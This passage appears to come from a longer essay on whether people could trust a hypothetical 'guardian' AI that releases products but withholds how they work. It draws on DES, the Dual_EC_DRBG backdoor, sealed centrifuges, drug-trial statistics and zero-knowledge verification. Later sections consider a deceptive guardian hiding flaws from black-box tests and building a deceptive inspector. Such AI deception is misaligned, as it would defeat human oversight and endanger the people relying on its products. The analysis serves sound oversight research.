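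Recall is the last and least reliable resort. After the Mirai attacks, the Chinese company Hangzhou Xiongmai announced a recall of some of its cameras, but many owners of such devices never learn that anything is wrong with them. If the guardian recovered 99 per cent of ten million products, 100,000 would remain, including those kept by anyone who wanted to do harm with them. The guardian could disable more of them by building in a remote off switch, but then owners would not fully control their own goods, and a false alarm could disable a million pacemakers at once.

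The guardian would also have to decide whether to give a reason for the recall. If it said that the enzyme could destroy heart valves, everyone who still had a bottle would know what it could do. If it gave no reason, people would look hardest at the products it had recalled, just as they could learn from which questions it refused to answer.

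## Institutions that delivered results and kept the explanation

Governments and companies have often released the results of secret work while withholding the methods or the reasons. None had a guardian's powers, but their histories show how long such secrets lasted, what ended them, and how much recipients could learn about what they were given.

### Radioisotopes from a secret reactor

On 2 August 1946, dozens of reporters gathered at a nuclear reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to watch the bomb project make its first shipment to civilian scientists. The shipment was a radioisotope, an unstable form of an element that gives off detectable radiation. A biologist can feed a little of it to an animal and trace the atoms through the animal's body. Before the war, physicists had made small amounts of radioisotopes in particle accelerators called cyclotrons, but the reactor could make far more.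 The day before the shipment, President Truman had signed a law that barred the government from sharing nuclear technology with other countries but let it distribute the reactor's by-products (Creager, 2009, *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*).

By early 1948, the government had made nearly 2,000 shipments of close to 100 kinds of radioisotope, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948). The Commission, which had taken over the bomb project, would not say publicly how its plants ran, but it required isotope users to publish what they learned. By 1955 it had sent out nearly 64,000 shipments, according to Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013).

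Customers could check these products completely. A hospital could use a radiation counter to confirm that it had received the right isotope in the right amount, and chemists had already studied many of the same isotopes from cyclotrons. Users knew why the products worked and lacked only the means to make them in quantity, so they gave up much less understanding than a guardian's customers would.

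Even this mild arrangement caused resentment, because for the first year the United States sent nothing abroad. By the middle of 1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests, 73 of them for medical research and treatment. An American working in Copenhagen wrote that European biologists had come to regard his country as "somewhat the same as Soviet Russia" in scientific matters. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, opposed exports because nobody could control where the isotopes went next. The other four outvoted him that August, partly because Canada had just started a reactor and could soon supply the isotopes.

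Foreign users had to report every six months and open their laboratories to visiting scientists. American officials also hoped to learn from the applications. Creager quotes one memorandum suggesting that a scientist who was expected to apply but didn't might be working against American interests. A guardian AI could draw similar inferences from who does and doesn't request its products.

In 1949 Strauss found that the Commission had sent a tiny amount of radioactive iron to a Norwegian military laboratory for research on heat-resistant steel, which might go into jet engines. He and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper treated exporting such materials as exporting nuclear knowledge, which the law prohibited. Oppenheimer told Congress that isotopes were no more useful for military atomic energy than a shovel. A few months later the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb, and Britain and Canada were soon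 selling isotopes with fewer restrictions, so the Americans no longer had a monopoly to protect.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the American government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. The government published the whole algorithm, so anyone could build it and confirm that it encrypted and decrypted messages, but IBM kept its reasons for the design secret.

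The most important choices were in eight tables called S-boxes. DES scrambles each block of a message in sixteen rounds, and in every round each S-box replaces six bits with four. A few simple equations can describe every other part of DES, so a badly chosen table would let an attacker work out the key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, had advised IBM, and many outsiders suspected that the tables hid a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the agency read messages.

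Mathematicians who met in 1977 to examine DES judged it sound but complained that they could not assess all of it. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss certain sensitive findings. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. The full study was classified, so the public could not check that conclusion either.

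Outsiders learned the reason for the tables by rediscovering the attack that the tables were meant to resist. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described a method that compares two messages with a known difference. Each round of DES mixes the message with part of the key, but the same key bits go into both messages, so they cancel out when the attacker looks only at the difference. The attacker can then follow the difference through the S-boxes, because some output differences are much more common than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences ever occur, and one of them occurs a quarter of the time. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use this pattern to work out the key.

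This attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, but the full sixteen rounds resisted it. Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* went to press, Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, revealed that IBM's team had known of the attack in 1974 and had built the cipher's tables, called S-boxes, to withstand it. He published the team's design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). Under one rule, no input difference to an S-box could produce the same output difference more than a quarter of the time. A difference must pass through many S-boxes, so an attacker has only a tiny chance of predicting its whole path. Even with later improvements, the attack requires the victim's machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen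 by the attacker.

The tables therefore contained a hidden strength, although outsiders had suspected a weakness. IBM kept quiet because the method worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened the American advantage in breaking foreign ones. The secret lasted about sixteen years, although outsiders worked out several of the design rules earlier by studying the tables.

This secrecy harmed people outside IBM. In the late 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and cryptographers soon broke versions of it by comparing pairs of messages, much as in the attack IBM had kept secret. FEAL's designers could have defended against the attack if IBM had published what it knew.

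#### The shorter key

The NSA also weakened DES. It wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and it settled with IBM on 56. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says the agency convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, and that most of the scientists consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. One scientist warned at a 1976 workshop that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day.

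Nobody announced such a machine by 1990, but breaking DES turned out to be far cheaper than he had expected. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, revealed that it had built one for less than 250,000 dollars. The machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. Trying them all would have taken nine and a half days. At the same speed, finding a 48-bit key would have taken at most 53 minutes, while finding a 64-bit key could have taken more than six years.

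Former NSA evaluator Richard George later denied that the agency had wanted a weak standard. He said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that DES "had to be as good as advertised" because American banks and the government would use it, and that the evaluators had not expected it to be used for so long. But the agency also had an interest in reading other people's messages, and a key just long enough for banks would have served both purposes.

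Outsiders judged the key more accurately than the tables. Anyone could count the possible keys and estimate the price of a computer to try them all, but judging the tables required knowing about an attack that was still secret.

### A random number generator with unexplained constants

The NSA's reputation for having secretly strengthened DES may have made people more willing to trust another standard thirty years later. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four methods of generating the random numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was slow and slightly biased, and its specification included constants that nobody had explained.

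The constants were two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator held a secret number s. At each step it computed the point sQ and released most of one coordinate as random bits. It then computed sP, and a coordinate of that point became its next secret number.

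Suppose the person who chose the points knew a number e such that P = eQ. After seeing one block of output, she could try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying this point by e gives sP, because e(sQ) = s(eQ). She would then know the generator's next secret number and could predict everything it produced afterwards, including other people's encryption keys.

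Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They could not say whether anyone knew e. Finding it from the points alone would have meant solving the hard problem that elliptic-curve encryption relies on, and an honestly chosen pair of points would have looked the same as a rigged one. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but the published ones remained the default.

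In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, apparently including this one. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in April 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Nobody has published the number e, so the backdoor is very strongly suspected but not proven.

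A backdoor may not stay under the control of the people who built it. In December 2015 the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Independent researchers worked out that in 2012 somebody had replaced the point Q that Juniper had chosen for its version of the generator, which could have let the intruder read customers' traffic. If a guardian built remote off switches into its products, it would have to protect them from the same kind of substitution.

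### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s the most advanced cryptography in the United States was classified, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The same was true in Britain. In 1970 James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, which nearly everyone had assumed was impossible. He had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks heard about the problem in 1973 and found one in an evening. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second in 1974.

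GCHQ told the NSA but not the public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially Williamson's method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found Cocks's in 1977. None of them knew about the British work, which GCHQ revealed in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. GCHQ had kept secret for 27 years that it was first, but outsiders found each practical method less than four years after GCHQ did.

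American officials worried about this public research. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the main engineers' association that discussing cryptography at its conferences might break export laws. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that he had acted on his own and that the government had not harassed scientists. But it also found that vague rules had created uncertainty that was "not conducive to creative scholarly work". The NSA's new director, Bobby Inman, had a bill drafted to let a government board restrict cryptographic publications for up to five years, but Congress showed no interest.

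### Uranium enrichment in sealed machines

Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s, enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall. A few passes make fuel for power stations, and many more make bomb material. Like the general-purpose machine in Drexler's scheme, the centrifuges can make both the safe product and the dangerous one.

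France and the United States got uranium centrifuges for their enrichment plants as a "black box". The operator runs the plant and sells the fuel, but the supplier's staff install the centrifuges, and the operator's engineers may not open them or see the designs. The operator can still check that the centrifuges work by measuring how much enriched uranium they produce and how much electricity they use.

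No customer is publicly known to have extracted the design from one of these plants. But France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and had little reason to risk a diplomatic crisis by stealing it. Russia has also sold sealed centrifuges to China, which later built its own. China had been working on centrifuges for decades, and outsiders cannot tell how much it learned from the Russian machines.

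Urenco lost its secret to an insider. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in 1974 he spent more than two weeks there helping to translate documents about an advanced German centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of companies that supplied the parts. The list was especially valuable because it let him order components from experienced manufacturers instead of learning to make them all himself.

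Even so, Pakistan needed several more years to make weapons-grade uranium. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until governments broke it up in 2003 and 2004. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, too late to recover the designs, and an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not properly served him with the summons.

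### AI developers in 2026

AI developers now make similar decisions about their strongest models. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but restricted its full ability to attack computer systems to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

These restrictions withhold a capability, and only temporarily. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are an estimated four months behind the best closed ones overall and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Other developers can close the gap without stealing anything, by training comparable models themselves. This head start is far shorter than the sixteen years IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret, but it may still be valuable if software companies use it to repair the flaws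 the restricted model finds.

In October 2026 OpenAI did almost the reverse of product-only release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) it published 722 mathematical manuscripts, including the proofs, by a model that it has not released. Many come with a version written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so readers do not have to trust the model. OpenAI says that the others may contain errors, and mathematicians will have to check those by hand.

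A guardian could do this in any field it left open, and people would lose little understanding. In a restricted field the explanation itself might be dangerous, so this model would not help there.

### What carries over to a guardian

As far as anyone knows, customers have not learned the design from sealed centrifuges. It got out because Khan, an insider, stole it. That would not happen to a guardian AI, which has no employees who could copy documents and leave. The record of supplying sealed centrifuges is therefore somewhat better evidence for releasing only products than the spread of centrifuges suggests.

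Competition would also matter less. Canada could build a reactor and other AI developers can train a model, but a guardian could stop anyone from doing either. It would have more trouble preventing discoveries like public-key cryptography, which needed only a few people with a good question. Cocks worked out his method in his head at home, where security rules kept him from writing anything down. A guardian could stop people from publishing such an idea, but only by monitoring ordinary conversation between mathematicians.

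The problem of trust would be worse with a guardian. People learned that the NSA hadn't weakened the S-boxes because academics rediscovered the attack, and came to distrust Dual_EC_DRBG mainly because Snowden leaked documents. A guardian would prevent rediscovery and would have no staff who could leak its secrets. Those secrets would be safer than the NSA's, but people would lose both ways of finding out whether it was telling the truth. An aligned guardian would lack the NSA's obvious motive to deceive, but its customers would see the same unexplained numbers whether or not it was aligned, and would have to rely on tests that reveal nothing about the mechanism.

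FEAL's designers were doing legal, useful work in a field next to a restricted one, and their cipher was weak because the people who knew about the danger said nothing. A guardian that closed part of biology would have to watch for the same problem, such as a hospital adopting a treatment that is unsafe for a reason only the guardian knows. It could tell the hospital to stop without saying why, but, as with an unexplained recall, withholding the reason would itself be a clue. It would also have to mark the boundary of the closed area clearly, or scientists would avoid safe subjects near it, as the Senate committee feared cryptographers would.

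Critics of DES needed no secret knowledge to see that its key was too short. A guardian could similarly reduce what people have to take on trust by keeping the unexplained part of each product as small as possible and letting outsiders judge the rest. For example, it could put a secret drug in an ordinary capsule whose ingredients any pharmacist can check.

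## Testing a technology whose mechanism is hidden

Premise 5 is that people can safely rely on products they can neither explain nor make. Whether that is true depends partly on how much they can learn from black-box tests, which measure only what a product does. Medicine has relied on such tests for decades.

### What a trial can establish

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which patients get a drug and which get a placebo. With enough patients, the two groups will be alike on average in age, diet, genes and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If more patients recover in the group that got the drug, the reason is almost certainly the drug or luck. Statisticians can calculate how likely luck alone is to produce such a difference, so researchers can test the drug without knowing how it works.

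Trials can also correct people who wrongly think they know how a treatment will work. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can lead to cardiac arrest. This seemed sound, but a randomised trial found that two of the drugs were killing people. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* reports that 4.5 per cent of the patients who took them died of irregular rhythms or cardiac arrest, against 1.2 per cent of those on a placebo. A guardian would understand the heart far better than those doctors did, but it could still make this kind of mistake, and a trial could catch it without relying on the guardian's assumptions.

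Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. In the United States the manufacturer only has to state this on the label. But it must tell the regulator what the drug contains and how it is made, because a trial tests only the doses that its patients took. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a treatment for anaemia, changed the formulation. Over the next few years some patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. This reaction had been very rare with the old version.

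The guardian would reveal little by disclosing a drug's composition, since a chemist with a sample could work out most of it. It would have more reason to hide the manufacturing method. If it did, outsiders would have to test finished batches, and such tests mostly find the impurities that someone thought to look for.

### How many people a trial would need

A trial that finds no harm does not show that the risk is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a drug kills a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that n people all survive is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if nobody in a trial of n people dies, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the true death rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of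 investigating safety signals* traces this "rule of 3" in the medical literature back to 1975 and notes that regulators recommend it for harms that come to light only after a drug is on sale.

A trial of 30,000 people with no deaths puts the upper limit on the death rate at 1 in 10,000. If 8 billion people then took the drug, the trial result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to 800,000 deaths. To be equally confident that no more than 1,000 people would die, researchers would need a trial of about 24 million people without a death. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 were pregnant, the limit for pregnant women would be 1 in 100.

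These figures assume that any victim would be obvious. Many harms also happen to people who never took the drug, so researchers need a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the rate would probably be below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they had to recruit similar patients who did not take it. Comparisons need far more people. If 1 person in 200 has a heart attack in a given year and the guardian's drug adds 1 more per 10,000 people, researchers would need nearly 8 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

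The guardian could make up for much of this by releasing a product in stages. If a drug kills 1 in 10,000 people within a month, a trial of 30,000 might miss it, but about a hundred of the first million users would die. That is terrible, but far better than the 800,000 deaths expected if all eight billion people took it at once. Hospitals could keep their own records, so people would not have to rely on the guardian's count.

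Releasing in stages works only when harms appear quickly and affect people one at a time. If a million identical implants will all fail in their tenth year, or whenever a patient takes a medicine that hasn't been invented yet, testers learn no more about those failures from a million safe users in the first year than from a thousand.

### Harms that arrive late

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. If a woman took it during a few weeks early in pregnancy, her baby could be born with severely shortened or missing limbs. Around 10,000 children were affected worldwide before the company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. A trial in men could not have revealed this harm, no matter how many it included. Tests on rats and mice could also have missed it, because those animals are largely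 resistant.

The harm from diethylstilbestrol took much longer to appear. American doctors began prescribing this synthetic hormone in the 1940s to prevent miscarriages, and they kept prescribing it after a controlled trial of about 1,600 women in Chicago had found by 1953 that it didn't work. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that is very rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug while pregnant with them, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Later estimates put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for exposed daughters.

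The Chicago trial would probably have missed the cancer even if the researchers had followed the children for twenty years. About 800 of the women received the drug, so they would have had about 400 daughters. If each daughter had a 1 in 1,000 risk of the cancer, the chance that none of them developed it would be about two in three. The Boston doctors found the link because the disease was so rare in young women that a handful of cases stood out. If the drug had caused a common cancer, the link might have gone unnoticed.

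Researchers have found a harm to the next generation without knowing its mechanism, so black-box methods can detect such harms, but not in advance. Showing by observation alone that a new drug is safe for users' grandchildren would take about fifty years. Someone who understood the drug might have good reason not to wait, for instance because it never reaches the ovaries or the womb. The guardian would know this, but its customers would have to take its word for it.

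### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Some philosophers think that trials are not enough even to establish that a drug works. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that a causal claim in medicine needs both evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and evidence that a mechanism links them. Correlations can have other explanations, including chance and a common cause. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives the example of a tongue-in-cheek trial from 2001. In 2000, someone prayed for a randomly chosen group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and the records showed that this group had gone home sooner than the others. Almost nobody concludes that the prayers worked, because no known mechanism could carry their effect into the past.

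As Williamson explains it, the Russo-Williamson thesis requires people to establish that a mechanism exists, but not to know its details. Several large, well-run trials can sometimes establish this on their own by ruling out other explanations, though he thinks this is very rare in practice. Patients might therefore know that the guardian's drug had cured them without knowing how.

The philosopher Alex Broadbent thinks that even this demands too much. His *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2010) uses the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in a Vienna hospital in the 1840s that fewer women died of childbed fever when medical students disinfected their hands. Semmelweis was wrong about the mechanism, and many doctors dismissed his results because they could not see how dirty hands would cause the disease. Broadbent argues that if germ theory had never been developed, the thesis would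 justify dismissing the results today, however much evidence had accumulated for disinfection. Williamson's later version largely escapes this objection, since enough evidence that disinfection worked would itself show that some mechanism was at work.

Critics of the thesis also cite the heart drugs, whose plausible mechanism misled doctors. But *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports the philosopher Holman's reply that drug companies' money badly distorted the research in that case. If so, the case is poor evidence that trials are better guides than mechanisms.

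Customers who don't know how the guardian's treatments work would have more trouble applying trial results to people outside the trial. Trials often leave out people who are very young, very old, very ill or pregnant, and doctors then have to decide whether to treat them. Williamson argues that a result carries over only if the relevant mechanisms are similar in both groups. For example, d-limonene, a compound in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not conclude that it causes cancer in people. Broadbent agrees that generalising is usually safer when people know the mechanism. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* is more sceptical, because researchers often miss some of the mechanisms that matter.

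People could get some of this assurance without knowing how the guardian's drug works. If it acted the same way in mice, pigs and monkeys, it would probably depend on something that mammals share. But this reasoning can fail if testers choose the wrong animals, as thalidomide shows. Testers could instead test each group of patients separately, or ask the guardian who should avoid the drug.

### An honest guardian and a deceptive one

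Testers can reasonably ask the guardian for help if it is honest but can make mistakes. It would not try to hide its errors and would help the testers, for example by telling them to watch patients' kidneys. If 1 in 100 of its products had a serious flaw and testing caught nine out of ten of these, a product that passed would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one.

That calculation fails if the guardian is deceptive, because a designer can hide a flaw that black-box testing will not find, so passing the tests would be little evidence of safety. The argument for product-only release assumes an aligned guardian, but customers, like the users of Dual_EC_DRBG, could not judge the designer's motives from a working product. They would have good reason to want checks that do not depend on the guardian's honesty.

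### Programs that come with a proof

One such check is a formal proof that a computer can verify, like the Lean proofs OpenAI published. Readers still have to trust the checking program and the starting assumptions.

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee applied this to software, so that an operating system could safely run a stranger's program. They presented the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), and Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* later described it in more detail. The user publishes a safety policy that states exactly what a program may do, such as which parts of memory it may read. The producer supplies the program along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. From the program's instructions, the user's computer works out a logical statement that is true only if the program obeys the policy, and a simple checker confirms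 that the proof establishes the statement. The program can then run without further checks. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the checker will usually reject them, and if it does not, the altered program still obeys the policy.

A guardian could use the same method for the program in an insulin implant. Regulators might set a policy that the program must never order more than a certain dose in an hour. A valid proof would assure patients of that limit, whoever wrote the program and whatever the reason for its choices. But the proof would cover only the policy, so the program could still give too little insulin unless the policy also ruled that out.

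Necula's method does not keep the program secret, because the user receives both the code and the proof, and a proof that a program is safe tends to reveal how it works. A zero-knowledge proof would solve this problem, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If Bob now counts 7,352 marbles in both buckets, he can conclude that the bags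 held equal numbers, but he can't tell whether they held 40 marbles each or 400. If the bags were unequal, Alice could fool him only by making one pair of buckets unequal to compensate and hoping that he left that pair unchecked, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If they repeat the whole procedure, her chance of fooling him both times falls to 1 in 100.

The same paper points out that any mathematical proof can be converted into a zero-knowledge proof. In principle, then, a guardian could lock the implant's program in a digital envelope, so that the guardian could not change it later, and prove that whatever was inside obeyed the public policy. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, estimated that proving even a fairly simple statement this way could take hours or days of computing. Cryptographers have since made such proofs much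 faster. But the patient would still need to know that the physical implant under her skin runs the program in the envelope, which the proof would not show.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, the inspectors would have to know that each object was a real warhead, but no government would let them see how it was built. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposed a physical version of the marble trick. The method sends neutrons through a warhead, and the number that pass through depends on its shape and materials.

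1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, perhaps from a missile on active duty, which they have good reason to believe is real.
2. In private, the host country works out how many neutrons get through each part of a warhead. It then preloads sets of detectors with the negative of this picture. For example, if 1,200 neutrons would register at some point with nothing in the way, and the warhead stops 500 of them, the host preloads 500 counts there.
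3. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead.
4. A machine sends neutrons through each warhead into its detectors. At the same point 700 more neutrons now register, which brings the count to 1,200.
5. If the warhead and the negative match, every detector shows about 1,200, the same as if no warhead had been there. The inspector could have predicted this blank picture, so it tells her nothing about the design.

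To pass off a fake warhead, the host must preload detectors with the fake's negative, and the inspector must happen to pair them with the fake. With one fake and one real warhead, this happens half the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. If one of ten objects is a fake, the chance of that pairing is 1 in 10. If the measurement also misses one mismatch in ten, the host escapes detection in a single round 19 per cent of the time.

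Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with small cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. When they compared identical arrangements, the detectors showed only random noise. They clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. In the fourth, they had replaced one steel cube with aluminium, and chance alone would have produced as large a difference about 1 per cent of the time, so they recommended a stricter test or more repetitions. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that could also tell apart isotopes, different forms of the same element.

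Marleau and colleagues stress that the method shows only that objects match. If the reference were an empty container, a hundred identical empty containers would pass. Mistakes could also reveal secrets. If someone forgot to turn on the neutron source, the detectors would show the whole negative, and if a warhead were slightly misplaced, they would show outlines of its parts. Repeating the test would reduce the chance of error, but each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours.

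For a guardian's products, the missing reference would be easier to find. Inspectors could choose at random an implant that patients had used in a successful trial, then check that the implants sold afterwards matched it, without learning what was inside any of them. This would rule out a harmful change made after the trial, such as the one with Eprex. But it would not detect a flaw that had not yet appeared when the trial ended, because the reference implant would have the same flaw.

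### Proofs about living things

To prove that the implant will not harm patients, the guardian would need a mathematical model of the human body, and the proof would apply only to that model.

Even Necula's proofs have this limit, because his theorem is about an idealised computer chip. If the real chip has a fault, a program with a valid proof can still misbehave. Engineers design a chip to follow its specification and can fix it when it doesn't, but nobody designed the liver that way. A model of the liver might leave out a protein that only some families carry, or a gut bacterium that turns a harmless drug into a poison. The patient could then die even though the proof was valid, much as the Castle Bravo calculation went wrong because of what it assumed about lithium.

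Effects on ecosystems are even harder to test for. From the 1930s, manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe gases for refrigerators because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Almost any test on people would have supported this. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break up the gases high in the atmosphere and that the chlorine released would destroy ozone. They found the danger by reasoning about the mechanism, before anyone had measured the damage. But in 1985 British scientists reported far more ozone loss over Antarctica than the models had predicted. The models had left out the reactions on the surface of icy clouds that caused it.

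Two chemists could work this out because the chemistry was open to everyone. If CFCs had come from a restricted field, only the guardian could have checked its own model. The model might have included the clouds from the start, or left out something else. A zero-knowledge proof would not help, because it could hide the model along with the product. People would then know only that the product was safe under assumptions they could not read.

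A guardian could let people test its hidden model by checking the model's predictions. Before each trial, it could publish a sealed forecast of the results, then open it afterwards. A long run of accurate forecasts would be good evidence that the model is accurate for products and patients like those in the trials. It would be much weaker evidence about a new kind of drug or about effects on the patients' grandchildren.

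### AI systems as inspectors

People could also ask another AI system to examine the guardian's work. If that system knew only the open sciences, it could test the products only as black boxes, though it could design cleverer trials and spot patterns that human doctors missed. To judge the guardian's reasoning in a restricted field, it would have to understand that field nearly as well as the guardian, and a thief could then steal dangerous knowledge from either system.

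For some products the inspector would need to know much less. To assess a short mirror peptide, it would have to know how the drug attacks bacteria, what else it affects in the body and how the body gets rid of it. This is ordinary pharmacology and would not help anyone build a mirror bacterium, so the guardian could also share it with human toxicologists. The guardian might therefore prefer to release products for which only the production method is dangerous to reveal, because outsiders could then check how they work.

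Where the mechanism itself is dangerous, the inspector could see everything but report only whether the product is safe. Arms-control experts planned something like this before the zero-knowledge method, with a sealed computer that would measure a warhead and show a green or a red light. Glaser and colleagues explain that this is hard because the host has to be sure that the computer leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* explores an alternative in which a neural network judges the measurements while they remain encrypted. But such a network has to be based on reliable knowledge of what a real warhead looks like, and nobody would have the equivalent knowledge for a new kind of medicine.

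People would also have to decide who should build the inspector. A deceptive guardian could build a deceptive inspector, while one built by people would probably be much less capable than the guardian. That matters less where the guardian can supply a formal proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Necula's checker, for example, was a simple program. For a claim about the human body that has no such proof, a weak inspector could miss the same mistakes that people would.

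The guardian and the inspector might also disagree about a drug, and people would have no way to judge the reasons of either. A larger trial might settle the matter if the suspected harm was common and appeared quickly. Otherwise the cautious choice would be not to use the drug, and some patients would die of diseases it could have cured.

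## Intellectual debt: using what nobody can explain

Patients already take drugs that nobody can explain, and most of them are better off for it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the hidden drawback intellectual debt, in an essay titled *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2019) that he later turned into a book chapter of the same title (Zittrain, 2022). People take on intellectual debt when they start using something that works before they know why it works. They may find the explanation soon, a century later, or never. Zittrain does not think people should always avoid this debt. Only a "consummate pedant", he writes, would turn down a life-saving drug because no one knew how it worked.

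Relying on experts is different from taking on intellectual debt. Few airline passengers know what keeps a wing up, but engineers do, and if a wing cracks they can work out why and which other aircraft are at risk. People who take on intellectual debt have no such expert to ask. Zittrain compares it to a magic trick whose secret is unknown even to the magician.

### Aspirin and other unexplained drugs

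Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971, John Vane explained that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, when researchers in Chicago showed in detail how aspirin disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. Both dates are reasonable, because scientists reduced this intellectual debt in stages.

Vane's discovery also explained why aspirin can make the stomach bleed, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. Drug companies then designed painkillers that would block only one form of the enzyme and spare the stomach. One of them, Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Five years earlier, pharmacologists had found that drugs of this kind reduce a substance that helps prevent clots, and had warned of the possible danger. The designers made a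 dangerous drug despite knowing part of the mechanism, but other people could use that knowledge to work out where to look for the harm.

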